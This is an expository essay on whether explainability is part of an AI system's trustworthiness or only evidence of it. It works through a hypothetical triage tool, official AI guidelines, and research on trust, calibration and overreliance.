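# Is explainability part of what makes an AI system trustworthy, or evidence about whether it is?

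## What is the difference between a component of trustworthiness and a cue to it?

Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain an AI system's outputs or workings to a given audience. It became a research subject of its own because many AI systems are black boxes, whose internal processes people largely cannot follow. Official guidelines for "trustworthy AI" usually list explainability beside accuracy, safety and fairness. Listing them together suggests that a more explainable system deserves more trust in the same way that a more accurate one does.

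The guidelines treat explainability as a component of trustworthiness, meaning a feature whose presence is itself part of being trustworthy. A rival view treats an explanation as a cue, meaning observable information from which people infer trustworthiness, rightly or wrongly. People deciding whether to act on a system's advice rely on cues because they cannot see directly whether the system deserves trust. In a used car, working brakes are a component of safety, while a stamped service book is a cue to the state of the brakes, and a seller can forge the stamps.

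When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse assigns an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which largely determines how long and where the patient waits. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision aid that recommends a level, which the nurse may accept or change. Three emergency departments in one US health system adopted it between 2021 and 2023. The tool uses age, vital signs, chief complaint and similar data to estimate the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It converts those risks into a recommended level and displays it with reasons in ordinary language. After adoption, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Some authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher. The study compares the periods before and after adoption, but the tool always displayed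 its reasons, so the comparison cannot show what the reasons contributed.

We can separate them by comparing two versions of such a tool that run the same model and recommend the same level for every patient. The plain version displays only the level. The annotated version adds a line of reasons, for instance that low oxygen saturation and an age of 81 raised the estimated risk of critical care. The question is whether the annotated version is more trustworthy or only gives the nurse more evidence about whether to trust it.

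### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not that party can monitor or control the other. Their examples distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts, because she knows that a manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

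Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is an intention, one step after attitudes in this chain. More importantly, neither definition makes trust a behaviour.

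Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. A nurse may trust a triage tool but have no time to consult it. She may also distrust it but follow it because the queue is long or her department discourages overriding it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a psychology review, reports mismatches in both directions. People often say that they trust a system and then do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to either. An experiment that finds more reliance has therefore not necessarily found more trust. For this reason, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) (2022) argues that researchers need separate measures, with questionnaires for trust and observed choices for reliance.

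*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes trust as a person's attitude and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies that attitude. Psychologists also often apply the word "trustworthiness" to what people believe about a system. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness, which is how far a system merits trust from a given person for a given task, from perceived trustworthiness, which is how far that person judges the system to merit it.

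How much trust a system merits depends on the person as well as the task. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, give the example of a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time. A novice who does worse alone has good reason to trust it, while an expert might reasonably require 95%. The system's performance can also differ between users. A melanoma classifier that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin merits different degrees of trust from a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient, even if both require 90%.

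A system can be more or less trustworthy than people think it is. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought. In the other direction, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants could not tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers, and rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Acting on such a judgement results in overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In another of Lee and See's cases, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

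Calibration is the match between people's trust, or their reliance, and what the system merits. Lee and See apply the term to trust, which can exceed the system's capabilities (overtrust) or fall short of them (distrust). They use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Calibrated trust differs from calibrated reliance. Suppose the triage tool recommends the right level for 90 patients in 100, and a nurse believes exactly that. Her trust in the tool as a whole is well calibrated, but if she accepts all 100 recommendations, she overrelies on the ten that are wrong. To do better, she has to identify those ten, which is what people most often hope explanations will help with.

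Some philosophers think that all talk of trusting machines is confused. As Everett and colleagues summarise this view, genuine trust requires a trustee who can act from good will or respond to commitments, so people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they are right to. In one survey, participants found it natural to say that they trusted "the AI" but unnatural to say that they trusted the moon. The question about explanations remains either way, because someone who thinks people can only rely on AI must still ask what makes a triage tool worth relying on. But the dispute raises a difficulty about good will, which the leading account treats as one of the three parts of trustworthiness.

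### Ability, benevolence and integrity

That account also comes from Mayer and colleagues. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain, so a gifted engineer may be hopeless with customers. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. The principles must be acceptable because a firm that pursues profit at all costs may follow its principle perfectly and still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects it.

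Mayer and colleagues show that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, with the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A highly skilled candidate with a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to the employee. If the employee confides a mistake, that candidate may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A kind candidate without skill may damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and so is trustworthiness as a whole. The 1995 model defines all three as perceptions. Benevolence, for example, is the extent to which the trustee "is believed to want to do good". Anyone who uses the model to describe actual trustworthiness has to drop the words "is believed to".

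Lee and See match these dimensions to three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation.

| In a person | In automation | Asked of a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Does it recommend the right level for patients like these? |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it respond to signs of illness, or to a quirk in the hospital's records? |
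| Benevolence | Purpose: why designers built the system, and whether its use fits their intent | Did its makers want to find the sickest patients, or to fill the most profitable beds? |

The translation addresses the difficulty about good will by attributing the good will to the designers instead of the machine. But "purpose" corresponds only loosely to benevolence. If designers built a system to exploit users, and a company used it exactly as they intended, the system would meet the literal definition of "purpose" without any benevolence. Everett and colleagues make much the same complaint about a questionnaire that follows this scheme.

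Explainability falls under process, but Lee and See's wording leaves open whether it is a component of trustworthiness or a cue to it. They define process as the degree to which the algorithms are appropriate to the situation and able to achieve the operator's goals. A system could satisfy that definition without anyone understanding it. They then say that operators will tend to trust automation if its algorithms are understandable and seem capable of the task. This remark is about what leads people to trust a system, whereas the definition is about whether the system deserves trust. Confusing the two can lead readers to conclude wrongly that an algorithm is better because people can follow it.

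Some questionnaires count understanding a system as part of trusting it. Among the trust scales that Everett and colleagues compile, one measures process with the statement "I understand how the system is supposed to work", and another has a subscale for transparency. If researchers add an explanation to a system and scores on such a scale go up, part of the increase may mean only that people understand the system better.

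### Explainability, transparency and the kinds of explanation

Transparency is broader than explainability. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency as enabling the people concerned to form an appropriate understanding of a system's capabilities and limits, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. It lists explanations as one of four common routes to transparency, along with model documentation, published test results, and statements of uncertainty. Documentation mainly helps people understand what the system can do (functional understanding), while explanations mainly help them understand how it does it (mechanistic understanding).

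A hospital can have transparency without explanations, or the reverse. A vendor that publishes the plain tool's error rates for each age group is transparent about something important but doesn't explain individual recommendations. A vendor of the annotated tool may give reasons for every patient's recommendation but keep the tool's test results secret.

Some writers draw the line elsewhere. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines explainability as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand it, which would cover nearly everything on Liao and Wortman Vaughan's list. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) separates explainability from transparency more sharply. It limits explainability, as XAI research uses the term, to extracting explanations from a model and delivering them. It calls a system transparent to a role, such as patient or auditor, when the system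 can in principle supply the information people in that role need. The narrower sense of explainability is more useful here because, if test results counted as explanations, good evidence about the value of testing would look like evidence for the value of giving reasons.

Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied computes these scores with Shapley Additive Explanations and then turns them into sentences. An example-based explanation shows similar earlier cases. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change, such as the oxygen reading at which the patient would have dropped from level 2 to level 3. A written rationale gives the "why" of a decision in prose. In *MetaExplainer* (2025), a system that produces several types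 of explanation on request, this form is meant especially for lay users.

People often group confidence scores and documentation with explanations. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and documentation describes the system's purpose, training data and test results. Whether these count as explanations is partly a matter of convention. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment with loan requests, even the condition "without explanations" included the system's confidence and its accuracy on test data. A different research team might have counted both as explanations and reported a different effect.

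The forms of explanation also differ in how directly they describe the model's workings. According to the loan study, example-based explanations do not usually give direct insight into how a model arrived at an output. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and its appearance does not guarantee this.

### The fixed-behaviour test

The component and cue views differ on what happens when an explanation is added to or removed from a system whose behaviour and purpose stay the same. On the component view, this changes how trustworthy the system is, while on the cue view it changes only how easy the system is to judge.

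The two triage tools are designed to be equal on all three of Lee and See's bases: performance, process and purpose. They recommend the same levels, run the same model and were made with the same aims. The nurse's position differs, because with the annotated tool she can see that a recommendation rests on a blood pressure reading she knows to be faulty. A defender of the component view therefore has to name something that the plain tool lacks and that isn't part of performance, process or purpose as the test holds them fixed. One candidate is a patient's claim to be told why they were sent to the back of the queue.

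The test has two limitations. Suppose the reasons help the nurse catch errors she would otherwise have missed. Patients then fare better with the annotated tool, although its recommendations are no better. People who count the nurse as part of the system will say that the system has improved, while people who count only the tool will say that the reasons were a good cue. The test also works only if a designer can separate the reasons from the model. If a hospital replaced its model with a simpler one that staff could read line by line, some recommendations would probably change too, and the comparison would mix the effect of explanation with that of accuracy.

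Trustworthiness is relative to a person's standards, which complicates the distinction. Schlicker and colleagues list an explanation for a system's recommendation among the cues, and explainability, alongside robustness and safety, among the technical functions whose improvement can change a system's actual trustworthiness. These are compatible because an explanation is a message, while explainability is the capacity to produce one. If a patient's standards include being able to obtain reasons, a tool with that capacity meets a standard that a tool without it fails. If any preference could serve as a standard, even one for blue screens, the component view would be trivially true. But Schlicker and colleagues say that standards are not arbitrary and refer to a common understanding of what makes systems trustworthy. The component view then depends on whether there is good reason for that understanding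 to include explainability.

Surveys of trust cannot settle whether explainability is part of trustworthiness or evidence of it. The first principle Everett and colleagues defend is that people infer trust. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program anyone's trust in it, because trust comes from the impressions people form, often quickly and from very little. Their example of the resulting mismatch between design and trust is interpretability, which is roughly how far people can follow a system's internal workings. Worries about the ethics and safety of black boxes led designers towards explainable AI, yet the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust is mixed.

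The mixed results are a good reason not to expect trust to follow automatically from explanations, but they do not show that explainability is merely a cue. Everett and colleagues describe these results as a tension between what should make a system trustworthy and what people actually trust, and in their example, interpretability seems to belong to the first category. A feature may be part of what makes a system trustworthy without affecting people's impressions of it, and the reverse is also possible.

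Whether a tool's reasons are a component of its trustworthiness or a cue to it determines why they are valuable. If they are a component, they are valuable in themselves, and the plain tool has a defect that no test result can make up for, even if no nurse would ever read the reasons. If they are a cue, their value depends only on their cue validity, which is how strongly they vary with the actual trustworthiness that people take them to show. A hospital that could check the tool's recommendations against what happened to 10,000 of its own patients might then learn more from the check than from the reasons. If the reasons sounded just as good for a wrong level as for a right one, they wouldn't help the nurse decide which to accept, and could do harm by making her more confident in both.

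## Why do guidelines list explainability as a property of trustworthy AI?

The bodies that wrote the best-known guidelines listed explainability because they wanted people to be able to contest decisions, engineers and auditors to find faults, and the public to accept the technology. They were not trying to settle whether explainability is part of trustworthiness or evidence about it. The first aim supports the view that it is part. The second uses explanations as evidence about the system, and the third is about whether people trust a system, which may or may not deserve it.

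*Signs for Ethical AI* (2020) reports that transparency and related terms such as explainability appeared in 73 of 84 ethics documents, more than any other principle. According to *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, some writers use "transparency" to mean tracing where data came from, while others mean explaining decisions or disclosing a system's limits.

### The wording of the official texts

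The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group, list seven requirements that systems should meet "in order to be deemed trustworthy": human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Explainability comes under transparency, which requires developers to explain systems and their decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". The word "deemed" is ambiguous, since a system can be deemed trustworthy because it meets a standard or because people think well of it.

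The group based the transparency requirement on an ethical principle it called explicability. It argued that explicability helps to build and keep users' trust, and that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it. The group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it suggested other measures, such as traceability, auditing and open communication about what the system can do. This concession fits poorly with a strict component view, under which no black box could be trustworthy. Substitutes make sense if explanations serve purposes that other measures can also serve.

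In the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the same group turned the seven requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves. More than 350 stakeholders piloted an earlier version. The online edition, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. The explainability questions cover whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continues to survey users on how well they understand those decisions. Neither question covers whether the explanations are faithful, so a hospital could answer yes to both about a triage tool whose explanations were clear and popular with nurses but wrong.

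*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applies the list to driver-assistance systems, whose users have no time for explanations. It notes that a modern car runs several such systems at once, so they cannot all give the driver their reasons at every moment. The paper still requires each system to be able to explain its output on request, and it includes courts, insurers and government agencies among the interested parties. Explainability here is a capacity the system has even if nobody ever asks for an explanation. This is what one would expect if explainability were part of trustworthiness, although a court would use the explanation as evidence about what went wrong.

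The European categories remain in use. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) build a training course for engineers, ethics committees and policymakers around ALTAI's seven requirements, which they treat as a common vocabulary. In early pilots, participants had difficulty deciding which requirement a problem fell under. Profiling employees' behaviour, for example, may raise a concern about privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending on the case and on who is judging it. Because the requirements overlap this much, the list is useful for sorting concerns but is weaker evidence that each requirement is a separate part of trustworthiness.

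The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives transparency and explainability separate entries. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

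The first version of the framework, which NIST is revising, shows the seven characteristics in a diagram. "Valid and reliable" forms the base because NIST considers it necessary for trustworthiness. "Accountable and transparent" has its own vertical box because it relates to all the other characteristics. "Explainable and interpretable" is in the same row as safety and fairness, with no special position.

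NIST gives a reason for treating transparency differently: "A transparent system is not necessarily an accurate, privacy-enhanced, secure, or fair system." It adds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities. This is very nearly the cue view, because it means that transparency helps people find out whether a system is accurate or fair without making it so.

NIST's reasons for including explainability are similar. Explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit, and explanations help operators and users gain insight into a system's "functionality and trustworthiness". If an explanation gives insight into a system's trustworthiness, that trustworthiness must consist at least partly of something other than the explanation. NIST also states its underlying assumption that people perceive risk when they cannot make sense of a system's output. This assumption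 is about perceived trustworthiness, and an explanation could remove the perception of risk without reducing the risk itself.

The same chapter, however, contains the strongest official wording for the component view. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. On this reading, the plain triage tool's accuracy cannot make up for its lack of explanations, just as a system's strong security cannot make up for unfairness. NIST qualifies this by adding that it is rare for all the characteristics to apply in every setting, and that organisations may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

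The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in May 2024) applies its robustness principle to systems, which should be "robust, secure and safe". Its principle on transparency and explainability instead applies to "AI actors", the people and organisations that build, deploy or operate systems. They should give people information about a system's capabilities and limits and tell them when they are dealing with AI. "Where feasible and useful", they should also explain the data, factors or logic behind an output plainly enough for the people affected to understand it. They should give anyone harmed by an output the information needed to challenge it. Transparency here is something people do, so it reflects more directly on their integrity than on the system's.

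The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* concedes that requiring explainability can make a system less accurate. Designers may have to reduce the number of variables until people can follow them, which may be a poor way to solve a complex problem. The requirement can also raise costs, which affects small firms most. Explainability could still be a component of trustworthiness rather than merely evidence of it, because components can conflict. A good ambulance is both fast and safe, for example, but a designer may have to give up some of one for the other.

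The international standards bodies ISO and IEC come closest to separating explainability from the qualities it might reveal. The abstract of their 2020 technical report, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, lists "approaches to establish trust in AI systems through transparency, explainability, controllability, etc." separately from ways to assess and achieve qualities such as reliability and accuracy. It therefore presents explainability as a means of gaining trust and accuracy as something to achieve. It does not say whether the system merits that trust.

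Two years later, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for technical systems in general, defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". This gives the component view some support, because by this definition a system that meets every expectation is still not trustworthy if nobody can confirm that it does. But verification does not require explanations, since a hospital can check even the plain triage tool against its patients' outcomes.

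### The argument from contesting decisions

The best argument for the component view in these texts is that people need explanations to contest decisions, a point both the European group and the OECD make. If a clerk typed an 81-year-old woman's age as 18, the triage tool might put her at level 4. She could learn from the vendor's published error rates that the tool is usually right, but only the reasons for her own recommendation would show her which entry to dispute. With the plain tool, she would depend on someone else noticing the mistake.

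A tool that can wrong a patient without giving her any way to object seems to lack something, even if it rarely does so, so the argument does not depend on how often such mistakes occur. The argument also fits the definition of integrity as adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Many patients would say that whoever decides how long they wait should be able to tell them why. They would see less integrity in a hospital that rejected this principle, arguably with good reason.

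But to benefit from reasons, the woman also needs a nurse who has time to listen and the authority to change the level. An explanation is only one part of a procedure for correcting decisions, and the procedure belongs to the hospital. A critic could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that the component of trustworthiness is the hospital's accountability, which the tool's explanations help support. Philosophers have also offered separate defences of the component view that address whether people have a claim to reasons even when no error is at stake.

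### From an appropriate process to a visible one

In *The Relationship between Trust in AI and Trustworthy Machine Learning Technologies* (2020), Toreini and colleagues tried to connect the official lists with ability, benevolence and integrity. They added predictability to these three dimensions and asked how four groups of "trustworthiness technologies" (fairness, explainability, auditability and safety) support the qualities on which people base trust.

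The groups appear together because each can plausibly affect trust, but they do so in different ways. Fairness and safety technologies change what the triage tool does. If engineers correct it so that its errors no longer fall mainly on one ethnic group, some patients will receive different levels. If they make it safer by having it refuse implausible readings, some recommendations will change too. Explainability and auditability technologies let people examine what the tool does, but giving reasons or keeping a log for auditors changes no recommendation. A classification based on what supports trust hides this difference, because both kinds of technology can increase trust.

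Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, proposed another scheme in work that includes *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He divides trustworthiness into basic performance, reliability, human interaction and aligned purpose. Performance and reliability correspond roughly to ability in Mayer and colleagues' model, and aligned purpose to benevolence. Human interaction has no exact counterpart in that model. It covers communication with people, including explainability, so Varshney's scheme makes explainability a component of trustworthiness.

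Guidelines can also reach the same result less deliberately, through Lee and See's notion of process. An algorithm can satisfy this notion without anyone understanding the algorithm. But people usually have to see something of a process to judge whether it is appropriate, so they can easily mistake seeing the process for the quality they want to judge. For example, Duenser and Douglas's summary of an account of performance, purpose and process in explainable AI, in *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), treats process as the user's understanding of how the system works.

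That summary reasonably describes what shapes people's perceptions. But using it as a standard for what merits trust would replace the requirement that the process be appropriate with a requirement that it be visible, and a process can meet either requirement without meeting the other. If the annotated triage tool faithfully reports that it lowered a patient's estimated risk because of her postcode, its process is visible but inappropriate. A version that ignored postcodes and gave no reasons would have a better process, but nobody could see it.

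In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues treat transparency both as a property of trustworthy AI and as evidence of trustworthiness. They first list it, with robustness and accuracy, among the characteristics that AI systems need to possess, and later among the perceived characteristics that reduce an observer's uncertainty about a system. In their model, someone watching a robot pour water cannot inspect its abilities, so they take smooth movement as a sign that it can do the job and become doubtful if it moves awkwardly. Perceived transparency works in the same way, and it can leave people more confident than the system's abilities warrant.

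Researchers who write about trust in AI pay far more attention to transparency than to most other qualities. Duenser and Douglas sorted 172 papers by the ethical principle under which each discussed trust. Of these, 108 fell under transparency and explainability, compared with 23 under accountability and 23 under reliability and safety. In many of the 108, researchers assumed with little evidence that explanations "build trust", and few examined whether the explanations were accurate. The papers came from a wider review of design patterns for responsible AI, so the proportions may differ in other samples.

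A later review, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar imbalance in 43 papers published since 2018 at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. The reviewers checked each paper for the dimensions of trustworthiness in the ISO vocabulary. Transparency appeared in 21 papers and explainability in 12, compared with three each for safety and reliability. The low count for reliability is striking in a literature about whether systems deserve trust, although some papers may have discussed it under other names, such as accuracy.

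The review also found that some papers base trustworthiness on being able to see into a system, while others base it on demonstrated reliability, regardless of how the system works inside. This disagreement is close to the one between the component and cue views, except that a supporter of the cue view can value seeing inside a system as a way of predicting its reliability.

### Openness in organisational research

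Researchers who study trust between people at work had the same dispute earlier, about openness. In *Organizational Responses to Crisis* (1996), Mishra based trust on the belief that the other party is competent, open, concerned and reliable. Competence and concern resemble Mayer and colleagues' ability and benevolence, but Mishra adds openness and ranks it equally with the others. On this account, a manager who tells staff the truth about coming redundancies is more trustworthy for doing so.

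In *Organizational Transparency* (2016), Schnackenberg and Tomlinson treated transparency as something that influences trustworthiness rather than part of it. They defined transparency as the perceived quality of the information that an organisation intentionally shares, and divided this quality into disclosure, clarity and accuracy. In their model, when a firm shares good information, stakeholders form a higher opinion of its ability, benevolence and integrity, and those opinions lead to trust.

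Mishra treats the manager's candour as part of what the staff are right to value in her, while Schnackenberg and Tomlinson say it affects what the staff believe about her competence and honesty. Their model resembles the cue view, but it defines transparency by the *perceived* quality of information, so a firm whose false report everyone believes counts as transparent. The model can explain how such a firm wins trust, but it cannot by itself distinguish that firm from an honest one. The same problem arises with an AI explanation that merely sounds faithful.

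In *Foundations of Organizational Trust* (2011), Pirson and Malhotra surveyed 1,298 stakeholders of four organisations to test six possible bases of trust: benevolence, integrity, managerial competence, technical competence, transparency and identification with the organisation. Which of these mattered depended on the kind of stakeholder. Contrary to expectation, transparency was not a significant predictor of trust alongside the others.

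This result counts against treating openness as an independent basis on which people trust organisations, but openness could still affect trust indirectly. If transparency works by persuading people of a firm's integrity, as Schnackenberg and Tomlinson propose, it will explain little in a statistical model that already includes perceived integrity. The result is therefore compatible with the cue view. The survey measured only what stakeholders thought, so it can't show whether openness makes an organisation *merit* more trust.

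The parallel with AI is also limited, because a manager chooses whether to be open and a neural network that cannot explain its output does not. Her silence can therefore be evidence of her character. With AI, the vendor makes the comparable choice, for instance when it could supply reasons for each triage recommendation and decides not to. If openness is part of anyone's trustworthiness here, it is more likely to be part of the vendor's than the model's.

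### Questionnaires that count understanding as trust

The component view also appears in the scales researchers use to measure trust. In *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (2000), Madsen and Gregor developed a scale of 25 statements about a decision aid, five for each of five constructs: perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One of the understandability statements is that it is easy to follow what the system does.

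Suppose that nurses rate the plain and annotated triage tools on all 25 statements, from 1 to 7, and that the annotated tool scores one point higher on each of the five understandability statements and the same on the rest. Its average is then 0.2 points higher. A researcher who reports only the averages will say that explanations increased trust, although the nurses find the annotated tool no more reliable or competent than the plain one and have no more faith in it.

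Körber's *Theoretical Considerations and Development of a Questionnaire to Measure Trust in Automation* (2019) presents a 19-item questionnaire. Four items concern understanding and predictability, including whether the respondent could understand why things happened. Two others are directly about trusting and relying on the system. Körber treated understandability as an influence on trust, so a researcher can report the two separately and see whether they are correlated. The researcher can't do this with a single trust score that adds up all 19 items, because that score already includes understandability.

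Including understandability in a trust score is defensible if the researcher wants to know how people perceive a system in general, and people may well consider being able to follow a system part of trusting it. But such a score cannot show that explanations lead to trust, because it already includes understandability, the supposed cause. It is even weaker evidence of actual trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often confused measures of trust, such as rating scales and people's agreement with a system, with measures of the properties that warrant trust. In 34 of the 43 papers, they found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measurement.

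An experimenter can avoid the circularity by scoring understanding, trust and reliance separately, and comparing each with how often the system is right. If the annotated triage tool raised only the understanding score, that would be a success for the explanation, but it would not show whether the nurses had become better at telling a correct triage level from a wrong one.

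## How does an explanation work if it is a cue?

If an explanation is a cue, it helps only people who can judge how strongly it indicates that a system is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument about public institutions long before the current debate about AI.

### Disclosure that people can assess

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) observed that British hospitals, schools and government departments were publishing more about themselves than ever, while people told pollsters that they trusted them less. She did not take the polls at face value, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. But she thought more disclosure was the wrong remedy, because deception is what damages trust, and secrecy often involves no deception. Patients, for example, have long trusted doctors who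 keep what they learn confidential.

O'Neill argues that people need trust where they have no guarantees, so they have to judge where to place it. To do that, they need information they can assess by tracing a claim to its source and then questioning or checking that source. Otherwise disclosure may provide "little but confusion", or force people to depend on experts to sort the information, which helps only if they already trust the experts. Disclosure can also make the information worse, as when a head teacher who knows that everyone will read a reference writes a bland one. C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) takes up O'Neill's claim that transparency and trust are in tension.

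The aim should therefore be well-placed trust rather than more trust. In her part of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), O'Neill gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades and was the only person more trust would have helped. She adds that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. In a report on machine learning in healthcare, the PHG Foundation (2023) applied O'Neill's warning to AI guidelines that seek more trust through more transparency, including the European expert group's.

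In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) adopted O'Neill's demand for "intelligent openness", meaning that information should be accessible, intelligible, usable and assessable. He compared two decision trees that predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Both classified 80.6% of the test cases correctly, and anyone can read both in full. But one consists of a few questions, while the other is a long chain of fares, ages and titles from which a reader learns little.

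Spiegelhalter also distinguished claims *about* an algorithm from claims *by* it. In one hospital trial, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain was 64% accurate overall, but it was right less than half the time when it indicated appendicitis and 82% of the time when it indicated non-specific pain. A junior doctor who knew only the overall figure could not have known which diagnoses to doubt. Explanations of single outputs might help, but Spiegelhalter warned that they may confuse or mislead, so researchers need to evaluate them too.

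The annotated triage tool's reasons do fairly well on his first three criteria, since the nurse can find, understand and use them. They do less well on the fourth. If the tool attributes a high estimated risk to low oxygen saturation, she can check on the monitor that the patient's oxygen is low, but not that the low reading raised the estimate. Confirming the reading may make her more confident that it did.

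### From the model to the user's judgement

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) presents a model, called MATCH, of how people form such judgements. The model has three stages: the attributes of the AI model, the system features that carry cues about those attributes, and how people process those cues. It covers trust as an attitude, not reliance.

The attributes are ability, benevolence and integrity, which Lee and See adapted to automation and Liao and Sundar similarly adapt to AI. Under ability, they include fairness between groups and whether users can improve the model. Under benevolence, they include the developers' intention to comply with privacy rules. Ideally, these attributes would determine how much people trust the system. Liao and Sundar distinguish attributes from cues even for accuracy. How well a model performs is an attribute, while the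 accuracy figure a vendor calculates from test data is a cue to it.

Cues reach people through affordances, which are properties of a system that suggest what someone can do with it. Liao and Sundar group these into AI-generated content, transparency and interaction. In the triage tool, the recommended level is AI-generated content, and a nurse who sees a silly recommendation learns something about the tool's ability. Transparency includes the tool's reasons, its published error rates and its documentation. Interaction covers how the tool looks and what the nurse can do with it, such as adjusting its settings. Some interaction cues are unrelated to the model. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar cite, people judging websites mentioned "design look" more often than any other cue.

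*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) applies MATCH to the coding tool GitHub Copilot and describes MATCH as a chain from the AI model's true characteristics to the user's judgement. The chain is often incomplete, since an attractive interface affects the user's judgement without reflecting any characteristic of the model.

Accordingly, Liao and Sundar treat transparency as something users can base trust judgements on "rather than inherently warranting trustworthiness". For example, disclosing a bad triage tool's true error rates makes the tool more transparent and should make nurses trust it less. Liao and Sundar therefore want explanations to raise trust in systems that merit it and lower trust in systems that don't. This can happen only if the information is true and its audience assesses it properly.

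People assess information in two ways. In systematic processing, they examine the content and reason about it. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb, such as trusting a system because a regulator has certified it. Another rule of thumb is that a system with explanations must be capable, and this assumption can contribute to overreliance. People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the motivation to examine the content or are unable to, for example because they have too little time or attention.

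The same explanation can therefore work differently for two readers. Liao and Sundar imagine an app that suggests diagnoses to Eric, who has no medical training, and to his doctor, Jessie. If the app explains a diagnosis by pointing to two symptoms, Jessie can ask whether those symptoms support it, while Eric may learn only that the app gives reasons.

### Warranted cues and expensive cues

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

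- **Truthfulness:** the system's makers use it without meaning to deceive.
- **Relevance:** it reflects the model's ability, benevolence or integrity.
- **Calibration:** it leads its intended users to judge those attributes about as favourably as they deserve.

Truthfulness concerns the makers' intentions, so it does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A vendor may sincerely but wrongly believe that its software reports what drove each recommendation. The explanation would then meet the truthfulness condition but fail the relevance condition, at least as a cue to the model's process.

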